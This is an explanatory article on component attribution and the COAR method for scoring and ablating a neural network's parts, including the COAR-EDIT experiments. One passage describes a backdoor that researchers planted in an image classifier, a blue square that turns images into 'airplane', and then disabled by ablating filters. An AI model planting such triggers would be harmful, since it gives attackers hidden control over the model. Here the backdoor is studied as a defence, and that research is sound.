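# Component attribution and COAR: explaining and editing a model's predictions through its internal parts

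## What does component attribution try to explain?

Component attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each of the model's parts a score for its contribution to that prediction. Adding up the scores should forecast the model's output after any chosen set of parts is switched off. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) introduced the idea in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, along with COAR (component attribution via regression), a procedure for estimating the scores. They were all then at MIT. They released the paper as a preprint in April 2024, presented it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vienna, and made their code public. Their experiments cover image classifiers and two language models that were small for the time.

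A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine what each step does. A typical image classifier has tens of millions of parameters. Anyone with a copy of the network can read them, but reading them does not explain why the network mistook a photograph of a ballpoint pen for a keyboard.

Much earlier research examined parts individually, looking for filters that respond to curves or neurons that store a fact. Shah and colleagues instead ask, "How do changes to model components collectively change individual model predictions?" "Collectively" matters because parts of a network can substitute for one another. If two filters both detect the clip of a pen, switching off either one may change nothing, while switching off both ruins the prediction. Testing one part at a time would miss this. The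 question is also about individual predictions. A filter that determines the prediction for the pen may be irrelevant to a photograph of a dog, so each example gets its own set of scores.

### Choosing the components

Shah and colleagues describe a trained model $M$ as a computation graph, a diagram whose nodes are calculations and whose edges carry results from one calculation to the next. A component is a node that has parameters. For example, a linear model with $d$ inputs multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, so it has $d$ components, one per weight.

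A larger network allows many such graphs. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, an analyst could take as components whole attention blocks, single attention heads (units that carry information from one position in the input to another) or even single parameters. Nothing in the model settles the choice. The paper gives attention heads as a typical example, but the experiments use other kinds of component:

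| Model | Data | Component | Number of components |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | convolution filter | 2,306 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | convolution filter | 22,720 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | row of a weight matrix | 82,944 |
| ViT | CIFAR-10 | neuron | 31,728 |
| Multilayer perceptron | CIFAR-10 | neuron | 3,072 |
| GPT-2 | TinyStories (synthetic children's stories) | row of a weight matrix | 64,512 |
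| Phi-2 | BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | block of ten rows | 55,552 |

A convolution filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across an image, and it responds wherever the image matches its pattern. ResNets consist largely of such filters. A ViT, or vision transformer, applies the transformer design to images and has weight matrices in place of most filters. Each row of such a matrix holds the weights that produce one number, that is, one neuron's value, which is why the paper's appendix describes the same 82,944 components of the ViT-B/16 as neurons. (The appendix also gives a slightly different count for the ResNet-18, 2,344.)

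Because Phi-2 is so large, its components are blocks of ten rows. This grouping gives it fewer components than GPT-2, although Phi-2 has roughly twenty times as many parameters. However, a block's score does not show which of its ten rows mattered, and two rows with opposite effects can cancel out, making the block appear to have no effect.

### Margins, ablations and counterfactuals

Before anyone can say that a component changed a prediction, the prediction has to become a number. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for every class, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. For an example $z$, meaning an input together with its correct label, Shah and colleagues track the correct-class margin:

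$$f_M(z) = (\text{logit of the correct class}) - (\text{highest logit of any wrong class})$$

Suppose the photograph of the pen gets a score of 6.0 for "ballpoint pen" and 7.5 for "keyboard", with every other class lower. Its margin is 6.0 − 7.5 = −1.5, so the prediction is wrong. The prediction is right when the margin is positive, and a larger positive margin means the correct class leads by more. The framework also allows other measures of correctness, such as the loss that training minimises.

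The margin comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022). They preferred it to recording only whether each answer was right or wrong, because that record omits the model's confidence and because their least-squares fitting suits continuous quantities better than yes-or-no ones.

Ablating a component means overriding its parameters, for instance by setting them to zero or adding random noise. Shah and colleagues set them to zero in most of their experiments. If $C$ is the set of all components and $C'$ is a subset of $C$, the component counterfactual $f_M(z, C')$ is the model's output on $z$ after ablating every component in $C'$. If nothing is ablated, $f_M(z, \emptyset)$ is the model's ordinary output.

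Any single counterfactual is easy to compute by setting the chosen parameters to zero, running the model on the image and reading off the margin. But there are too many to run them all. A model with $N$ components has $2^N$ possible ablations, which is about $10^{694}$ for the 2,306 filters of the ResNet-18.

### Component models and component attributions

A model's computation graph is one answer to the question of how its components combine. It specifies every step, and running it gives the exact result of any counterfactual. Shah and colleagues call this answer "correct but not satisfying". The graph is as complicated as the model itself, and a reader who has all of it must still run it to learn whether a given filter mattered. The researchers therefore look for a much simpler function that gives nearly the same results.

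Their Definition 1 sets out what kind of function this is. Number the components $c_1, \dots, c_N$ and write each ablation as a list of $N$ digits, the ablation vector $\mathbf{0}_{C'}$, with a 0 for every component in $C'$ and a 1 for every component left intact. A component model for the example $z$ is a function

$$g^{(z)} : \{0,1\}^N \to \mathbb{R}$$

that takes such a list and returns an estimate of $f_M(z, C')$. The zeros and ones are its only input. The image and the weights do not appear, because the analyst has fixed both beforehand.

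Definition 2 narrows this to the linear case. A component attribution for $z$ consists of one score $w_i^{(z)}$ per component and a constant $b^{(z)}$, such that

$$f_M(z, C') \approx g^{(z)}(\mathbf{0}_{C'}) = b^{(z)} + \sum_{c_i \notin C'} w_i^{(z)}$$

In words: start from the constant and add the score of every component still in place. A positive score means that the component's presence raises the output, so ablating it should lower the margin by that amount. (The paper's formula for scoring a component by ablating it alone subtracts in the opposite order, and gives scores of the opposite sign.)

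Suppose a toy model has three components with scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −0.8, and a constant of −1. The forecast for the intact model is their sum, a margin of 0.7, which means a correct prediction. Without the first component, the forecast falls to −1.3 and the prediction is wrong. Without the third, it rises to 1.5 because that component lowered the margin. Without both, it is −0.5. The constant is formally the forecast for a model with every component ablated, but reading it that way would be unwise because COAR estimates it from ablations of a small share of the components.

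The reason for judging scores by such forecasts is the intuition that someone who understands how the parts shape a prediction should be able to tell how it would change without some of them. Forecasts can also be checked, unlike explanations that merely look plausible. An analyst can pick a set of components whose joint ablation was not used to estimate the scores, ablate it, and compare the measured margin with the forecast. However, this tests only part of what "understanding" suggests. A high score shows that a filter supports "ballpoint pen" on this photograph, but not what pattern the filter picks up or what later layers do with it. Shah and colleagues leave the interpretation of single components to other methods.

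Adding up fixed scores is also a strong assumption. In the earlier example, two filters both pick up the clip of the pen. If the margin is 3 when at least one of them is intact and −1 when both are gone, the best linear fit to the four possible cases, weighted equally, gives each filter a score of 2 and sets the constant to 0. It predicts 4 with both filters, 2 with only one and 0 with neither. The scores correctly show that both filters matter, but every prediction is off by 1. Shah and colleagues concede that they had no prior reason to expect a linear function to work for real networks, whose components interact in highly non-linear ways, and they justify using one by its measured accuracy.

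### Ablation is not removal

After a filter's weights are set to zero, later layers still receive a value from it, but that value is the same on every image. Training adapted those layers to the values the filter normally produces, so the constant can push their activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes on its way to an answer, into ranges that ordinary inputs never produce. Shah and colleagues accept this disturbance and aim for scores that predict the change in output it causes.

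A high score is a limited measure of importance because it shows that the output depends on a component's weights not being zero, which is weaker than showing that the network used something the component detected. For example, a filter might produce almost the same large value for every image. That value carries no information about the picture, but later layers may depend on it as a fixed offset. Setting the filter's weights to zero could then ruin the prediction and give the filter a high score, even though replacing its value with the one it produces on another image would change almost nothing.

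The opposite error is also possible. Some networks are trained with dropout, which zeroes random units during training. Such a network may have learned to rely on a backup component whenever a value is exactly zero, in which case an important component would get a low score.

Shah and colleagues chose zeroing because it was common in the literature, but COAR works with any ablation method. They also tried a milder method that shrinks the activations of the ablated components by a constant factor. The scores therefore depend on the ablation method as well as on the choice of components and output.

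### Datamodels and LIME

Surrogate modelling is an old technique that replaces a complicated function with a simple approximation and then studies the approximation. Ilyas and colleagues applied it to training data to learn how a network's output on one image would change if certain examples were left out of the training set. They wrote each subset of the training set as a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every example included, and fitted a linear function from that list to the correct-class margin. Component attribution also fits a linear function from a list of zeros and ones to the margin, but the entries in the list stand for the model's components instead of training examples.

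The change greatly reduces the computation needed to collect the data. Every observation for a datamodel requires a newly trained network, and Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 of them on random halves of CIFAR-10 alone. A component counterfactual requires only one run of a network that already exists. The object of study also changes from the networks that a training procedure tends to produce, which a datamodel describes, to one particular network.

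In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), an older related method that attributes a prediction to parts of the input. It divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels and greys out random selections of them. It then fits a linear function that predicts the probability of a class based on which patches are present, giving more weight to altered versions closer to the original. In a Harvard position paper, *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) group LIME, datamodels and COAR together as linear approximations. They argue that attribution to input features, training data and components is one problem, and that the three fields differ far more in perspective than in technique.

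The three methods share the same algebra, but a zero means something different in each. In a datamodel, it means that the network was not trained on a particular example. Ilyas and colleagues count this as an advantage over methods that work on pixels, because it is easy to leave an example out of training but hard to remove part of a picture, since a grey patch is still something in the picture. Component attribution lacks this advantage because a zeroed filter is a substitute for the original filter, much as a grey patch is a substitute for the original pixels.

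LIME was also meant to give explanations that a person could understand. Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of words or patches in each one, and warned that no user can be expected to understand a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to it, even if the model is linear and the user can inspect every weight. A list of 22,720 scores for unlabelled filters does not meet that standard. Shah and colleagues call their linear function interpretable in the weaker sense that each component's contribution is a single number. One can look up, sort and add these numbers, which is enough for a program that has to choose which components to ablate.

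## How does COAR compute its scores, and how accurate are they?

Running all $2^N$ ablations is infeasible, so COAR estimates the scores from a random sample of them. The analyst first chooses the components, the output to track, the ablation method and the ablation fraction $\alpha$, which is the share of components to ablate at once. COAR then ablates a random set of $\alpha N$ components, records the resulting margin on the example and restores the weights. It does this $m$ times, with a new random set each time. For the ResNet-18, each set holds about 231 of the 2,306 filters, and $m$ is 50,000.

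The second step is a linear regression. It finds the constant and the scores whose forecasts come closest, in squared error, to the recorded margins:

$$\min_{b,\,w}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(b + \mathbf{0}_{C_j}^{\top} w - f_M(z, C_j)\right)^2$$

Here $C_j$ is the $j$-th random set, and $\mathbf{0}_{C_j}^{\top} w$ adds up the scores of the components that the $j$-th ablation left in place. (The conference version of the paper misprints the 0 in this formula as a 1.) The procedure needs no gradients or retraining. It works by switching parts of the model on and off, which is why Shah and colleagues can present it as a method for models ranging from random forests to deep networks.

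### Why ablate many components at once?

A toy model shows what the joint ablations add. It has components $a$, $b$ and $c$, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when ablated, and it outputs $2\max(a,b)+c$. Either $a$ or $b$ alone is enough to supply the 2, so ablating only one of them doesn't change the output.

The obvious alternative to COAR is leave-one-out, which ablates each component alone. Removing $a$ leaves the output at 3 because $b$ is still there, so $a$ gets a score of 0. Similarly, $b$ gets 0, while $c$ gets 1. A regression over all eight subsets instead gives each component a score of 1, with a constant of 0.5.

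| $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | True output | Leave-one-out forecast | Regression forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The leave-one-out forecasts have a correlation of 0.50 with the true outputs, and the regression forecasts have a correlation of 0.87. The regression gives $a$ a score of 1, the difference between the average output with it (2.5) and without it (1.5). The averages differ because half of the subsets without $a$ also lack $b$, and in those the output drops by 2. Real networks show similar behaviour. The LessWrong post *Do tabular foundation models repair themselves* says researchers have observed "self-repair" in large language models, where other components compensate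 for an ablated one and the output barely changes.

The toy model makes COAR look better than it should, though, because it ablates half of the components on average, while COAR's main experiments ablate 5% or 10%. In the toy model, $a$ matters only when $b$ is missing, so if each component has a 5% chance of ablation, the regression gives $a$ and $b$ scores of only 0.1 each, against 1 for $c$. Those scores are right on average at that ablation rate, which removes both $a$ and $b$ once in 400 tries. But someone who deliberately removed both would expect a loss of 0.2, when the actual loss would be 2. COAR also loses nearly all of its advantage over leave-one-out, with a correlation of 0.92 against 0.91.

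Simple backup pairs therefore probably explain little of COAR's lead in real networks. A more general and more important difference is that leave-one-out measures a component's effect in an intact network, whereas a COAR score is close to the component's average effect in networks that already lack many other parts. In the ResNet-50, a 5% ablation removes 1,136 filters, and a filter's effect in the remaining network can differ considerably from its effect in the intact one.

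### What the regression cannot determine

Shah and colleagues describe random sets of exactly equal size, so the data don't determine the scores uniquely. If every ablation leaves $K$ components in place, adding a number $t$ to every score and subtracting $tK$ from the constant changes no forecast, so both versions fit the data equally well.

In the toy model, ablating two of the three components at a time gives outputs of 2, 2 and 1, depending on which component survives. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 with a constant of 0 fit these outputs perfectly. Scores of 0, 0 and −1 with a constant of 2 fit equally well, but they give $c$ a negative score even though it never lowers the output. Ablating each component independently, so that the number ablated varies, would remove the ambiguity.

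The ambiguity does not affect the ranking of the components, or correlations at a fixed ablation fraction, where every forecast moves by the same amount. It can change the forecast for the intact model and the sign of a score near zero, but it has little effect on large scores. In the ResNet-50, changing the constant by one unit of margin shifts each score by about 0.00005, while the highest scores that Shah and colleagues display for six randomly chosen filters lie between 0.017 and 0.042.

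### The test and the four baselines

The main experiments use three image classifiers:

| Model and data | Components | Ablation fraction | Ablated runs per image ($m$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82,944 rows | 5% | 200,000 |

For every test image, Shah and colleagues compared the forecasts with the margins measured after ablating new random sets of components. They used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they show no linear relationship. They computed it separately for each image and then averaged over images. This test is demanding because predicting that some images are easier than others doesn't raise a method's score. The forecasts have to capture which ablations reduce the margin more for each image.

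The test is lenient about level and scale, which correlation ignores. Forecasts that were all 2 units too high, or twice as spread out as the true margins, could still have a correlation of 1. Definition 2, however, requires the forecast to approximately equal the margin.

COAR was compared with four other methods. Leave-one-out is similar to activation patching, which is common in research on language models, but is applied to weights. Gradient-times-parameter approximates leave-one-out without running any ablation. It multiplies the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to small changes in a component's weights, by the change needed to bring those weights to zero. The approximation is good if the output changes nearly linearly as the weights go to zero.

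As printed, both formulas have the wrong sign for this purpose. The one for leave-one-out is

$$w_i^{(z)} = f_M(z, \{c_i\}) - f_M(z, \emptyset),$$

which is negative for a helpful component. Used in Definition 2, such scores would give a good method a negative correlation. The published correlations are positive, so the experiments presumably used the opposite sign.

The other two baselines, neuron conductance and internal influence, date from 2018. Both adapt integrated gradients, which attributes a prediction to parts of the input by accumulating gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Shah and colleagues treated the importance scores from these methods as component attributions, although the methods were not designed to predict the effects of ablations.

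### Results on image classifiers

The table gives the average correlations from the conference version. The first row for each model uses the same ablation fraction as the data behind COAR's scores. (The paper's text differs from its chart by 0.01 in a few places; these are the chart's values.)

| Model | Fraction ablated in the test | Internal influence | Neuron conductance | Gradient-times-parameter | Leave-one-out | COAR |
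|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-18 | 12.5% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.5% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5% | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
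| ViT-B/16 | 7.5% | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| ViT-B/16 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

COAR comes first in every row, but the size of its lead varies a lot. In the first row for each model, it beats leave-one-out by 0.31 on the ResNet-50 and 0.23 on the ResNet-18, but by only 0.11 on the ViT. In those rows, leave-one-out does as well on the ViT as COAR does on the ResNet-50, and even the one-step gradient estimate reaches 0.54 on the ViT.

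The likely reason is that the ViT tolerates ablation better. Shah and colleagues found that zeroing 15% of the components badly hurts the ResNets' accuracy but not the ViT's. If a network works much the same without some of its components, effects measured in the intact network should remain fairly accurate. The other rows fit this explanation, since leave-one-out loses accuracy faster than COAR on all three models as more components are ablated.

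On a typical ImageNet photograph, COAR's forecasts have a correlation of 0.65 with the ResNet-50's actual margins, so they explain about 42% (0.65 squared) of the variance in the margin from one random ablation to another. The explained share is 56% to 58% for the ResNet-18 and the ViT, while leave-one-out explains only 12% on the ResNet-50. COAR is much more accurate than the other four methods on the ResNets, but its individual forecasts can still be far off.

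COAR beats leave-one-out on all ten published example images, as well as on average. The examples are five random test images from each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and COAR's correlations on them range from 0.66 to 0.82. The gap between the methods is smallest on a CIFAR-10 image (0.78 against 0.71) and largest on an ImageNet image (0.66 against 0.28).

COAR's correlations fall below 1 for two reasons. The true function is not linear, and the estimates are noisy because the regression fits one number per component, plus a constant, from a limited number of runs. The ResNet-18 has about 22 runs per fitted number, the ResNet-50 has 4.4 and the ViT has 2.4. Some of the ViT's shortfall may therefore come from too little data rather than from the linear form, but the published figures do not separate the two.

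### Other models and other outputs

Shah and colleagues also ran COAR on two language models, with an ablation fraction of 2.5%. For GPT-2, they used 1,000 stories from the TinyStories dataset and 200,000 ablations. They measured the output as the correct-class margin for the next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over the tokens in each story. The forecasts correlated with the true values at 0.85 on average. For Phi-2, they used 500 questions from BoolQ, which the model answers with 83.6% accuracy, and 100,000 ablations. The correlation was 0.66.

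The lower figure for Phi-2 has several possible causes. Its components are blocks of ten rows, there are fewer than two runs for each number to be fitted, and its output is a single yes-or-no margin, whereas GPT-2's output is averaged over a whole story, which may smooth out some irregularities. The paper reports no baselines for either language model, so these results show that a linear fit works on GPT-2 but not that COAR is needed to find one. Leave-one-out might also find one, since it does well on the ViT, which is also a transformer.

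In one of the smaller tests, a fully connected network with one layer, trained on CIFAR-10, had the highest correlation of any image model, 0.85, even though each ablation removed half of its neurons. This makes sense because each neuron in such a shallow network adds its own contribution to the logits, and the main source of non-linearity is that the highest-scoring wrong class can change. A small ViT on the same data reached 0.65. On CIFAR-10 test images corrupted with blur, noise, snow and other effects, the ResNet-18's correlations stayed roughly between 0.6 and 0.8.

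The method also works for outputs other than the margin. Shah and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on chest X-rays and tracked its logit for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The correlation was 0.7 at the 5% fraction used for fitting and 0.6 at 10%.

### Changing the fraction or the ablation

Ablating too large a fraction of the components leaves a network that no longer resembles the one under study, while ablating too small a fraction produces few cases where several components fail together. Shah and colleagues chose their fractions by checking how much random ablations lowered accuracy and whether the resulting margins still correlated with the original ones.

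The fraction of components ablated during fitting affects the scores. For the ResNet-50, one set of scores was fitted at 5% and another at 10%, and both were tested at fractions from 1% to 30%. The 5% scores did better on small ablations and the 10% scores on large ones. A component's score therefore depends partly on how many other components are ablated, as expected from the toy model.

Shah and colleagues write that accuracy "decays gracefully" as the test ablations grow beyond those used for fitting. This fits the ResNet-18, whose correlation falls from 0.75 to 0.68 when the ablated fraction rises by half. The drop is larger on the ResNet-50, where doubling the fraction lowers the correlation from 0.65 to 0.48 and the explained variance from 42% to 23%. With smaller ablations of 1%, the correlation rises to 0.89 for GPT-2 but stays at 0.66 for Phi-2. They take the decline as a hint that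 a linear function may be too simple, and suggest trying decision trees or kernel methods, which can represent interactions between components.

All of these tests use random sets of components, usually hundreds or thousands at a time. They provide little evidence of how well the scores predict the effect of removing a few deliberately chosen components.

COAR's scores predict more accurately when the ablation is gentler. On the ResNet-18, Shah and colleagues halved the filters' activations instead of zeroing their weights, and fitted the scores with 20% of the filters ablated. The average correlation was above 0.75 at most ablation fractions from 1% to 40%, a far wider range than with zeroing. This is expected, since almost any smooth function is closer to linear over a shorter distance.

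Shah and colleagues also compared the two sets of scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists in the same proportions and around 0 for unrelated ones. For most images, the similarity was between about 0.5 and 0.8, which they call high. The scores from halving do help predict the results of zeroing, but at this level of similarity the two methods still disagree about many individual filters.

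### What the scores cost

COAR needs one forward pass (a run of the model on the example) for each ablation it samples. Leave-one-out needs one forward pass per component, plus one for the intact model. Gradient-times-parameter needs only one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, regardless of the number of components. Integrated gradients needs a series of forward and backward passes, but still far fewer than either ablation method.

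| Model | COAR, passes per image | Leave-one-out, passes per image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50,000 | 2,307 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 100,000 | 22,721 | 4.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 200,000 | 82,945 | 2.4 |

These figures are for one image. Scoring all 50,000 ImageNet validation images on the ResNet-50 takes five billion forward passes, followed by 50,000 regressions. Shah and colleagues used a cluster of machines with nine data-centre GPUs each, and a solver that runs the regressions on GPUs.

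COAR also works with fewer runs. In the paper's ResNet-18 experiment, cutting the sample from 50,000 runs to 10,000 lowered the correlation only from about 0.70 to 0.65, and COAR still beat leave-one-out with 5,000. On the ResNet-50, it still beat leave-one-out with 20,000 runs, slightly fewer than leave-one-out requires, so its advantage on that model does not come merely from using more computation.

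The last result came from fitting 22,721 numbers to 20,000 runs, so infinitely many sets of scores match the data perfectly, and least squares alone does not determine which set to use. The solver must have used another criterion, such as a penalty on large scores, but the published formula contains no penalty.

Shah and colleagues did not report the same experiment for the ViT, where leave-one-out comes closest to COAR's accuracy and might match it if COAR used a smaller sample. They say COAR's main computational bottleneck is the number of forward passes, and suggest that choosing the sets carefully instead of at random could reduce it.

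## Can the scores be used to change a model's behaviour?

The accuracy tests ablated random sets of components. Editing a model is a harder test of the scores, because the editor must use them to pick, from thousands of components, the few whose ablation will change certain predictions without affecting the others. Shah and colleagues built a procedure called COAR-EDIT to find out whether the scores are good enough for this.

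### From scores to edits

Every edit has target examples, on which behaviour should change, and reference examples, on which it should not. Definition 3 in the paper calls the ablation of a set $C_{\text{edit}}$ an $(\epsilon, \delta)$-effective edit if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\,|f_M(z, C_{\text{edit}}) - f_M(z, \emptyset)|\,\big] \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[\,|f_M(z, C_{\text{edit}}) - f_M(z, \emptyset)|\,\big] \ge \delta$$

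The margin changes by at most $\epsilon$ on average across the reference examples and by at least $\delta$ on average across the target examples. Because both conditions use absolute values, gains on some reference images cannot offset losses on others, but an edit that moves the targets in the wrong direction can still satisfy the second condition. The experiments specify a direction and report accuracies and average margins instead of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$.

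COAR-EDIT begins by estimating COAR scores for every target and reference example. It then computes a two-sample t-statistic for each component $c_i$:

$$\tau(c_i) = \frac{\mu_i(S_T) - \mu_i(S_R)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\sigma_i^2(S_T)}{|S_T|} + \dfrac{\sigma_i^2(S_R)}{|S_R|}}}$$

Here $S_T$ and $S_R$ are the sets of target and reference examples, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of the component's scores over a set. The editor ablates the $k$ components with the lowest $\tau$ to raise the outputs on the targets, or the $k$ with the highest $\tau$ to lower them.

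Suppose there are 10 target and 50 reference images, and each filter's scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 in both sets. Filter A averages −0.030 on the targets and −0.028 on the references. It lowers the margin about equally on both sets, so its $\tau$ is only −0.6. Filter B averages −0.012 on the targets and 0 on the references, which gives a $\tau$ of −3.5. Ablating A would raise the margin on the targets more, but COAR-EDIT ablates B first because B has no average effect on the references. If B's scores varied four times as much from image to image, its $\tau$ would shrink to −0.9, since its average would then be a less reliable estimate of its effect on new images.

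The statistic measures only a difference, so it can select the wrong filters. A filter that averages 0 on the targets and 0.02 on the references gets a $\tau$ of −5.8 and ranks ahead of B, but ablating it does nothing for the targets and harms the references. Someone editing the model would notice this only by checking accuracy on other images as $k$ grows.

With a single target image, the target variance is zero, and the ranking depends on how unusual each filter's score on that image is compared with its scores on the reference images.

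### The five experiments

| Edit | Components ablated | Result on targets | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one ImageNet error (ResNet-50) | 3 of 22,720 filters | "keyboard" becomes "ballpoint pen" | average margin unchanged |
| Forget "chain-link fence" (ResNet-50) | 8 of 22,720 filters | accuracy 66% → 20% | overall accuracy unchanged |
| Worst group, Waterbirds (ResNet-50) | 210 of 22,720 filters | 64% → 83% | average accuracy not reduced |
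| Worst group, CelebA (ResNet-50) | 26 of 22,720 filters | 47% → 85% | test accuracy down 5 points |
| Disable a planted trigger, CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | 25 of 2,344 filters | 37% → 84% | accuracy without trigger down about 1 point |
| Resist misleading text (CLIP ViT-B/16) | 300 of 82,944 rows | synthetic text 51% → 89%, real text 54% → 86% | accuracy without text unchanged |

For the pen, the target was the one misclassified photograph and the references were 50 random ImageNet images. The average margin doesn't show some large changes on individual images. The margin rose by as much as 3.59 or fell by as much as 5.44 on other pictures with pen-like objects, while the pictures whose margins didn't change looked nothing like the pen.

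Shah and colleagues then made a separate edit for every image in the ImageNet validation set that the ResNet-50 got wrong. Each edit corrected its image, but the median validation accuracy after an edit was 75.18%, down from 75.36%. On 50,000 images, that is about 90 fewer correct predictions, so this is a poor way to repair a classifier. It does show that a few filters can decide a single prediction.

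The filters ablated in these edits came mostly from late in the network. The paper's evidence is that three layers near the output supply more than a quarter of the ablated filters, but this is weak evidence because those layers hold 27% of all the filters. Better evidence is that most of the 512-filter layers in the last group supply more of the ablated filters than layers twice their size in the previous group.

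To make the ResNet-50 forget chain-link fences, Shah and colleagues used 10 pictures of them as targets and 50 random images as references. The model forgot the class only partly, since it still recognises a fifth of the fences, while guessing among 1,000 classes would get 0.1% right. The edit also affected other kinds of picture. On a dataset of sketches, accuracy on the class fell from 54.9% to 27.5% while overall accuracy stayed at 24.5%. Similar edits with 15 filters worked for folding chairs, military uniforms and revolvers.

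The next two edits address a common failure in which a classifier relies on a feature that merely goes along with the right answer in the training data. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and a model that learns to read the background does badly on waterbirds shown on land. In CelebA the task is to recognise blond hair, and the model does worst on blond men, who are rare in the training set. The targets were 10 waterbirds on land and 20 blond men, with equal numbers of other training images as references. (The main text and the appendix disagree on the number of examples in several of the experiments; these are the appendix's figures.)

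The CelebA edit also raised accuracy averaged over the groups from 84% to 90%. But test accuracy fell by 5 points from 96%, which more than doubled the number of errors. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how much the rare group matters.

In the fourth experiment, Shah and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden pattern that an attacker can use to control a model's answers. They put a small blue square in the corner of half the airplane pictures in CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 on the altered data. Adding the square to test images made the model label many of them airplanes, and accuracy dropped from 89% to 37%. The targets were ten training images with the square, and the references were the same images without it, which is a good design because the two sets differ only in the square. After the edit, the correlation between the model's margins on test images with and without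 the square rose from 0.41 to 0.92, so the square lost most of its influence on individual predictions as well as on the average.

CLIP classifies a picture by matching it to written labels, and text in the picture can mislead it. For example, it may classify a household object as a taxi if a note with the word "taxi" is stuck to it. Shah and colleagues used 25 images with computer-generated text as targets and the same images without text as references. They also used generated text to choose $k$. The improvement on photographs of real notes is the most convincing of the five results, because they used no such photographs to compute the scores or choose $k$.

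### How much credit do the scores deserve?

Shah and colleagues emphasise that the edits need few examples and no further training, but the edits do need labels. On Waterbirds and CelebA, they chose $k$ by tracking the worst group's accuracy on a validation set, which requires knowing which group each validation image belongs to. This is a legitimate way to set a parameter, but someone who doesn't yet know which group the model fails on could not use it. Similarly, the backdoor edit removes a trigger that the editor can already paste onto images, but it doesn't help find an unknown one.

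The edits also take a lot of compute. Scoring 60 images on the ResNet-50 takes 100,000 forward passes per image, or six million in total, which is more than four times the number of images in the ImageNet training set.

The most important gap is that neither version of the paper compares COAR-EDIT with another editing method on the same test. Shah and colleagues do describe its gains on Waterbirds and CelebA as comparable to those from specialised training methods. They acknowledge that ablation is probably not the most effective way to edit a model. They wanted to learn whether the scores are useful and whether large models can be edited without gradients, and in the conference version they call the experiments a proof of concept.

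That aim still calls for a comparison with edits guided by leave-one-out scores, which is missing. COAR predicts the effects of ablating 5% or 10% of the components better than leave-one-out does, but every edit in the table ablates about 1% or less, and the pen edit ablates 0.01%. A network without three of its filters is almost intact, and leave-one-out measures effects in the intact network directly. Leave-one-out also needs less than a quarter as many runs as COAR on the ResNet-50. It could plausibly find edits that are as good or better. The five experiments show that COAR's scores are good enough for this kind of editing, but leave open whether their extra accuracy improved the edits.

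### Does locating a behaviour help to change it?

The part of a model responsible for a behaviour is not always the best part to edit to change that behaviour. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found this for facts stored in language models.

The researchers located facts with causal tracing. In one example, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle" cuts that to 0.001. They then copy internal values from the undisturbed run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time. If copying the values at certain layers restores the probability, those layers carry information about the fact.

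The edits mainly used ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Across 652 facts, the strength of the tracing effect at a layer was almost no help in predicting how well an edit there would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13).

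One reason is that ROME's success varied little between layers. It averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so ROME could overwrite a fact nearly anywhere. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points of explained variance. They found the same pattern when they located facts by zeroing representations, which is closer to ablation.

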